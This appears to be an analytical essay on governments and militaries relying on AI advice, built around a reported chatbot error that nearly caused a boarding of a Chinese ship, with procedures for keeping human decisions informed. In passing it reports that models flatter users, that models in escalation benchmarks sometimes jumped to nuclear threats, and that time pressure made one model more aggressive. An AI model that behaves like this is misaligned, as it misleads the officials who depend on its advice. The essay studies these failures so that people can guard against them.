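On 18 September CNN revealed that a chatbot's mistake had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relied on four people familiar with the episode. Their account, which The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells in detail, runs as follows:

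1. An analyst with the US special operations headquarters for the Pacific, in Hawaii, gave a chatbot information about the ship. It included details from the manifest, other public information and secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications.
2. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out across the military.
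4. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
5. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage.

The error arose at the second step, when the chatbot interpreted the evidence. Nobody had asked it whether to board. A prime minister who took only facts from a machine could still think carefully about the flag state, the law and the danger to her sailors, and then order a needless boarding because of the same kind of mistake.

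The third step made the error harder to see, because a commander reading a standard report had no reason to suspect that its central claim came from a chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

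Published accounts do not show whether the officials caught the mistake through a routine check, because someone found the claim odd, or by luck. The difference matters because a routine check would probably catch the next false report too. CNN also could not learn what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

Neither the Pentagon nor the headquarters in Hawaii answered CNN's questions. A defence official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to the "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The official neither confirmed nor denied the story, according to which the intelligence was checked after the aircraft had taken off.

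One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", though a boarding might have led only to a serious diplomatic quarrel. Something similar had happened without AI in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port, with China's agreement, and found none. The dispute did not lead to fighting. An officer who remembered the Yinhe would have had reason to ask how anyone knew what was on board in 2026, and whether the ship could be inspected by consent. But in 2026, unlike in 1993, the United States was fighting a war in the same waters, so a frightened crew or a nearby warship could more easily have started a fight.

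CNN's sources said that chatbots had produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and that no single set of rules governs their use. The incident shows that one analyst's unchecked answer could reach a boarding team, but it cannot show whether AI has made American intelligence less reliable overall, because the number of such errors is unknown, as is the number of accurate reports that analysts wrote with AI's help.

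Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate both this incident and Minab. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they want standards that would keep every AI-generated error out of finished intelligence. No standard can prevent every AI error, just as none can prevent every human error, but an investigation could find out how the officials caught the error in this incident. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who wants the two countries to agree on ways to stop technical failures from becoming crises. He says they could do this without sharing their algorithms or military models.

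### Speed and strategic success

The military's case for these tools is strongest where speed is clearly useful. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations, said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers more than 160 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a warning that slow may arrive after the danger has passed or the aircraft has been hit. Conley was describing his own command's success, but his claim is specific and the military could check it against its records.

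Cooper's broader claim is that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". A faster decision may well be better when the target is a mobile missile launcher, which could be gone in an hour. Buildings don't move, but planners had a reason to hit many of them at once, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond. That was a reason to launch the missiles quickly, but not to spend less time finding out what the buildings were.

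Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, questions what this speed achieved. He told O'Connor that the military used targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems did not assess whether hitting more targets would win the war. In his view, leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were then surprised by the result.

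The course of the war gives his argument some support. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that American forces had mostly run out of listed targets in Iran. The first attack had killed Iran's supreme leader, but in late November his son led the country, Iran was still striking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Destroying most of the listed targets does not seem to have been enough to win the war.

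Cooper maintains that the campaign met its military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours and American interests. He and Feldstein could both be right about the facts, because thirteen thousand strikes can destroy many ships and missiles without reopening a strait or producing a government that wants peace. Whether that is a success depends on the aim, as in Renic's example of Ukraine.

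Feldstein has less evidence that leaders confused activity with progress. He infers it mainly from what they said and how the war turned out, but they may have been too optimistic for other reasons, such as expecting Iran's government to collapse when its leader died. The confusion is also much older than AI, as the body counts in Vietnam showed. O'Connor compares Cooper's message about targets with remarks by General LeMay during the Korean War and by Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, during the war in Afghanistan. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), John Arquilla, a specialist in military strategy, places Iran in a long series of strategic bombing failures.

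The word "betrayed" in O'Connor's title is therefore too strong. His own article says that former officials thought the systems had largely done what people had programmed them to do. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, argues in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* that AI is bad at strategy because it lacks a deep understanding of the world, copes poorly with new situations and flatters its users. But he only presumes that the United States used AI to plan its strategy. His advice that nobody should use it to guess the outcome of a war is also doubtful now that AI systems forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. A leader who had asked one how likely bombing was to bring down Iran's government might have received a useful warning.

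As the tools' defenders point out, people, not software, chose to start the war, demanded more than 1,000 targets on the first day, cut the civilian-protection teams and decided what would count as victory. The software may still have influenced these choices, because war is more attractive to a leader who expects to cripple the enemy in a day. In January, a month before the attack, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy. Nobody has shown that such expectations changed the decision to attack, and finding out would require records of what Trump's advisers told him about how long the war would last.

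Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, cares more about whether anyone checks the results than about whether a person or a machine makes the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures will repeat those assumptions faster. A system that counts strikes cannot correct them unless someone also records whom the strikes killed and what changed afterwards. Lewis says militaries don't get tools to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask suppliers for them.

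## Rules and procedures for keeping the human decision real

Many governments have made public promises similar to Admiral Cooper's assurance that a human always makes the final decision about a strike. Most of these promises require a human only at the last step of a decision.

### What governments have promised

The United States drew up the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. The declaration has no legal force. It covers both weapons and decision-support systems for leaders (Steene and Jenks, 2023, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*).

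In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised human control in some form: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan.

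| Commitment | Main words | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Train users to "make appropriate context-informed judgments" | How long they have to judge; nuclear weapons |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warnings, advice and all other uses of force |
| Seven nuclear-armed states | Humans will control nuclear use | The wording varies, and Israel and North Korea have made no such promise |
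| Pope Leo XIV, October 2026 | "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" | Who oversees, and who enforces it |
| Andy Burnham, November 2026 | "humans must always retain control over AI systems" | How leaders should treat a machine's advice |

The version of the Declaration that the United States released in February 2023 called for human control over every action critical to informing a decision to use nuclear weapons, which would have covered warnings and advice. The final version, from November, has no nuclear clause. Under it, senior officials should oversee how a military develops and deploys its most consequential systems, but only more general clauses on law, care and training cover how those systems are used.

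The pope's wording is the most demanding. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports that he told AI scientists that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must remain under informed human oversight. A person who approves a strike without seeing the evidence for it is not informed. One of his examples was putting someone on a list of targets, according to Mediafax's *Papa Leon al XIV-lea, avertisment privind inteligența artificială*. That happens well before anyone orders an attack. The pope has no power to enforce this oversight. He said that the principles are already known and the institutions are missing, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*.

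Burnham, the British prime minister, worries mainly about AI that builds better AI without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the four guardrails he proposes: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks, independent experts check their work, and the public benefits. A prime minister could support all four and still approve whatever a chatbot recommended. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his call with Donald Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". If Trump is right, the safe use of AI depends on how the president takes advice.

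### What approval leaves open

Suppose a law requires the prime minister to approve every boarding at sea but sets no rules for how she decides. Her approval would count as human approval whether her staff gave her an hour or 20 seconds. It would also count if she saw only a score and a summary from the system that proposed the boarding, without the manifest or the intercepted messages, or if refusing was hard because the helicopters were already in the air when the form reached her.

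The dispute about Lavender, Israel's targeting system in Gaza, shows how little we learn from knowing that a person approved a strike. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept, but a person approved the strikes in both accounts.

Records of how often officials refuse a system's recommendations can help to detect empty approval. If 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong and an official refuses only one, at least 19 bad recommendations have got through. A low refusal rate is harmless if the system is nearly always right, so testing for empty approval requires cases with known answers. Airports already test screeners this way, using software that adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage and records whether the screener notices. A ministry could similarly plant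 errors in its exercises. In Erskine's report on decisions to use force, Renic suggests virtual-reality exercises that vary the speed, to find out how much time pressure officials can take before their decisions get worse.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A leader can protect her own judgement by writing it down before she sees the machine's answer. A useful note includes the option she favours, how likely she thinks it is to work, and what fact would change her mind. If she reads the machine's answer first, she may shift her view towards it and then mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

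Medicine offers good evidence of that drift. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to reduce overreliance on AI advice in an experiment where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make a choice before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the methods that worked best, so busy officials may abandon those methods.

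Deciding first can also make people too stubborn. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower. The West Point experiment can't show which effect is stronger in the military, because every cadet judged the aircraft first and there was no comparison group.

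An X-ray usually has a right answer, and a radiologist's career does not depend on defending a first impression of one. But once a prime minister announces her view, she has a reputation to protect and her ministers have a reason to agree with her, so the notes should stay private until everyone has written one. If the government keeps the notes, it can later count how often she was right when she and the machine disagreed, and see whether she improves on the machine's judgement.

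### Questioning the machine

Staff can ask a model for its sources, but a long explanation of its reasoning may make an answer more persuasive without making it easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and others in which explanations helped because checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. Staff can ask for details they can check, such as the exact clause of a treaty or the date of a satellite photograph.

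American intelligence agencies already require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, and since 2015 their standard has defined "very likely" as a probability of 80% to 95%. Officials could hold a chatbot's brief to the same standard. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested the effect of stated doubt on 404 people answering medical questions. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people accepted fewer wrong answers, but still accepted some. The doubt has to appear in the right places, because a model that hedges every sentence doesn't help a minister.

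Asking an AI the same question in opposed ways takes little effort. One analyst asks for the best case for boarding the ship, another asks for the best case against, and a third asks neutrally what the government should do. Evidence from 1984 suggests that a similar method works on people. Charles Lord and colleagues gave students studies about the death penalty. Telling the students to be fair did little to reduce their bias, but asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side worked much better.

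Staff should also ask the model each question several times. For 11% of the escalation prompts in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a model's five answers ranged from no escalation to a nuclear threat or strike. If a model gives an extreme answer 20% of the time, a single attempt will probably miss it, but five attempts have a 67% chance of producing it at least once.

Someone may pick the answer they like, as South Korea's politicians did with Gemini. A cabinet office can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance and reporting every answer and how often it came up. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so consulting several helps mainly when they disagree, because staff can then see which points to check.

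### Someone to argue against the advice

Yee-Kuang Heng, a public policy specialist at the University of Tokyo, proposes in Erskine's report that Australia's defence analysts set up a "challenge function" to question AI-assisted intelligence. He wants officials to do this routinely in calm periods, so that it is already a habit when a crisis comes.

Most of the evidence comes from business schools and psychology laboratories. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups of MBA students who had to argue against a proposal made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. They were also less satisfied and less willing to work together again, which would matter in a cabinet that meets every week. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one who was playing devil's advocate.

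George Ball, in President Johnson's cabinet, sincerely opposed the war in Vietnam, and his colleagues treated him as the official devil's advocate. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, wrote in 1968 that this arrangement made everyone feel better because Ball had spoken his mind and the others had listened. The escalation continued. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments, but Hamas still surprised the country in October 2023.

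The challenger should therefore have real doubts and access to the original reports, and the prime minister should have to answer her strongest objection in writing. Even then, a good challenger will sometimes persuade a leader to reject correct advice.

### Splitting the work into parts that people can check

The bounded tasks that Pozniak and Sania recommend are easier to test, and they also let officials check the steps that lead to a diplomatic decision, even though nobody can verify in advance that the decision will turn out well.

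Those checks matter because small errors add up. Suppose a recommendation to board a ship depends on five findings, including who owns the ship and what the pumps are for, and each has a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, all five will be right only 59% of the time. Checks that catch and correct half the errors raise this to 77%.

Liu and Gao provide some evidence on how to check, though they tested AI models rather than officials, and the task was finding flaws in computer code. They gave 11 versions of these models notes about the code, some of them false. False assurances that a safety check was present raised the share of real flaws that some models missed by up to 19 percentage points. False claims that a check was missing did no significant harm, because the models looked for the check and found it. Warnings in the instructions did not reliably help. When the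 notes contained false assurances, having one model test each claim in a separate step, then showing it which claims had failed, raised its accuracy by 12 points. The gain for a second model was about half as large and may have been due to chance.

If people behave similarly, the reassuring parts of a brief need the most checking. "The flag state will not retaliate" is easier to accept without question than "the ship is carrying weapons parts".

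Splitting the work takes more staff. Somebody still has to weigh the findings together, because all five can be correct and a boarding may still not be worth the risk.

### Training, logs and reviews

Nobody has shown that training explains the West Point cadets' results, but aviation research offers more direct evidence about the effects of training. In a 2000 study, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people monitor a simulated flight with automated aids that sometimes failed. People trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from the aids, but they missed just as many problems when the aids gave no warning. Crews of two did no better than people working alone, so adding a second signature may achieve little.

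Training also has to reach the right people. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) distinguishes the "integrators" who fit a system into an organisation from the developers who build it and the officials who use it. Integrators should make sure that users understand what the system does. Before a war, they should find gaps in understanding like the confusion at Central Command over whether Maven would catch old data.

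A log records the question, the model and its version, every answer, the leader's earlier note and her final decision. In Erskine's report, Ashley Deeks recommends open reviews of AI errors, modelled on reviews of civilian casualties. A review of this kind can establish whether a cargo assessment was right. Decisions to use force are harder to review. Müller and colleagues give the example of a pre-emptive strike based on an AI's reading of enemy troop movements. After the strike, it is nearly impossible to prove that the enemy was not about to attack.

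Knowing the outcome can also distort a review. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rated a surgeon's decision as worse when the patient died, even though the surgeon had known the same facts in both cases. A reviewer should therefore grade the procedure before learning how the crisis ended.

Another problem is the small number of cases. A leader would need about 60 recorded disagreements with a machine before anyone could tell a 63% success rate from coin tossing, which would take six years at ten disagreements a year. Senior officials who stay longer and handle more cases are easier to assess.

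Logs also have drawbacks. A foreign intelligence service would want to read them, and officials who expect an inquiry may stop writing down their doubts.

### The CRAFT principles and the advice on going to war

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) offer policymakers a more general set of rules in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*. The three work at Stellenbosch University in South Africa and published the principles in July. The last column applies them to the cargo ship.

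| Principle | Practice | With the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Choose what the model does, and stay able to work without it | Analysts still read some manifests themselves |
| Rigour | Treat its output as unverified until someone checks the original sources | Someone finds the pumps in the manifest |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision it contributed to | One official answers for the cargo assessment |
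| Fairness | Look for people and views that the model under-represents | Staff read the flag state's own newspapers |
| Transparency | Disclose its use, in more detail as its role grows | The report states that a chatbot identified the cargo |

Transparency would have helped most in the case of the false report about the Chinese ship. A government can tell its own commanders that a chatbot was involved even when it must keep the report secret from the public. Accountability can go wrong if a ministry makes a junior analyst responsible for work they had no time to check. Fourie and colleagues have not tested whether the principles improve decisions, but they followed their own rule by disclosing that a language model helped prepare the document.

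The recommendations in Erskine's report directly address the decision to go to war. Jenny Davis, a sociologist, would prohibit governments from automating that decision and require senior experts, such as experienced officers and intelligence specialists, to take part in it. People who understand only the software would not be enough. Erskine wants designers to avoid making AI systems seem human and to build in reminders of their limits. Davis and Erskine warn governments against cutting the time for checks, because staff may come to see the checks as redundant.

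Benjamin Zala, who studies nuclear weapons, would restrict what governments do with AI-assisted warnings. For example, they might use a warning to help a submarine or missile crew move out of danger, but not as a reason to attack.

Osonde Osoba, another contributor, objects that slow procedures may make an enemy more tempted to attack, because it may expect to win before the government has decided how to respond. Renic's call for some slack in the system therefore carries a risk, at least for countries whose forces might not survive a first strike. The recommendations come mostly from argument and historical cases, so they can't show how much slack is worth that risk.

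### A border incident with six hours to decide

Suppose shells from a neighbouring country kill three soldiers at a border post at 2 pm. The neighbour says its troops were returning fire. The army has found the guns and wants to destroy them before they move at nightfall, around 8 pm.

| Time | What people do | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The security adviser writes one neutral question and appoints a challenger; the foreign minister telephones the neighbour | Nothing |
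| 2:20 | Analysts separate what they know from what they presume, and check the main facts against the originals | Translates intercepted messages and searches records of past incidents |
| 3:00 | Each minister privately writes down a preferred response and the chance of retaliation | Nothing that ministers can see |
| 3:30 | Two other analysts put prepared questions to two models and keep every answer | Lists options, argues for and against each, and forecasts the neighbour's response |
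| 4:15 | The challenger and a specialist on the neighbour investigate the largest disagreements | Finds documents they ask for |
| 5:00 | The cabinet compares its notes with the forecasts and argues | Nothing |
| 6:30 | The prime minister decides and gives her reasons; a lawyer confirms that the order is legal | Nothing |
| 7:00 | Officers prepare; an analyst checks the main facts again with a fresh source | Flags new reports that contradict them |

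At 3:30 the analysts ask some of the questions without mentioning the deadline, because time pressure made one model much more aggressive in Payne's games. Leaving the deadline out also helps the adviser see what it really limits. The guns may move at 8 pm, but the army could look for them again tomorrow, and the soldiers could leave the exposed post tonight.

Suppose the ministers' average estimate of the chance of retaliation after a strike is 60%, and the models' estimate is 25%. The specialist reads the past incidents behind the forecast. The neighbour ignored most earlier strikes, but those hit empty positions, and this time crews are sleeping beside the guns, so she trusts the ministers' figure more. In another crisis she might find that the models were right and that anger had distorted the ministers' estimate. The challenger notices that neither model's suggestions include a joint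 investigation into who fired first.

The prime minister decides to pull the soldiers back, demand an investigation and keep the strike as an option. Another leader might reasonably have ordered the strike. Whichever she chose, she should be able to defend the decision in parliament without mentioning the models. The next day, before anyone knows how the dispute will end, an official from outside her office reviews the log.

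### The same incident with ten minutes

Now suppose that an AI warning system reports more guns preparing to fire, and the prime minister has ten minutes. The second model and the opposed questions go first, because somebody would have to read all the answers. The ministers' notes and the full cabinet discussion go next. The lawyer's advice must already exist, in a list of responses that the government approved in calmer times. What remains is short:

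1. In the first minute, the commander moves the soldiers into shelters. The prime minister tells an aide what she would do on the facts she has, and the aide writes it down.
2. By the fourth minute, the duty officer has looked for a second source on the one fact that matters most, whether the guns are about to fire. The source must not depend on the same sensors or software.
3. The prime minister then hears the machine's recommendation and its main reason.
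4. One person gives the best argument against it and says what would happen if she waited.
5. She decides. If the second source has not confirmed the warning, she chooses the response that is easiest to reverse.

The check in the second step should be the last one dropped, because a false warning can make every later step pointless. If this warning is false, the soldiers will only have spent a few minutes in a shelter, but a strike on the guns would have killed the gun crews for nothing.
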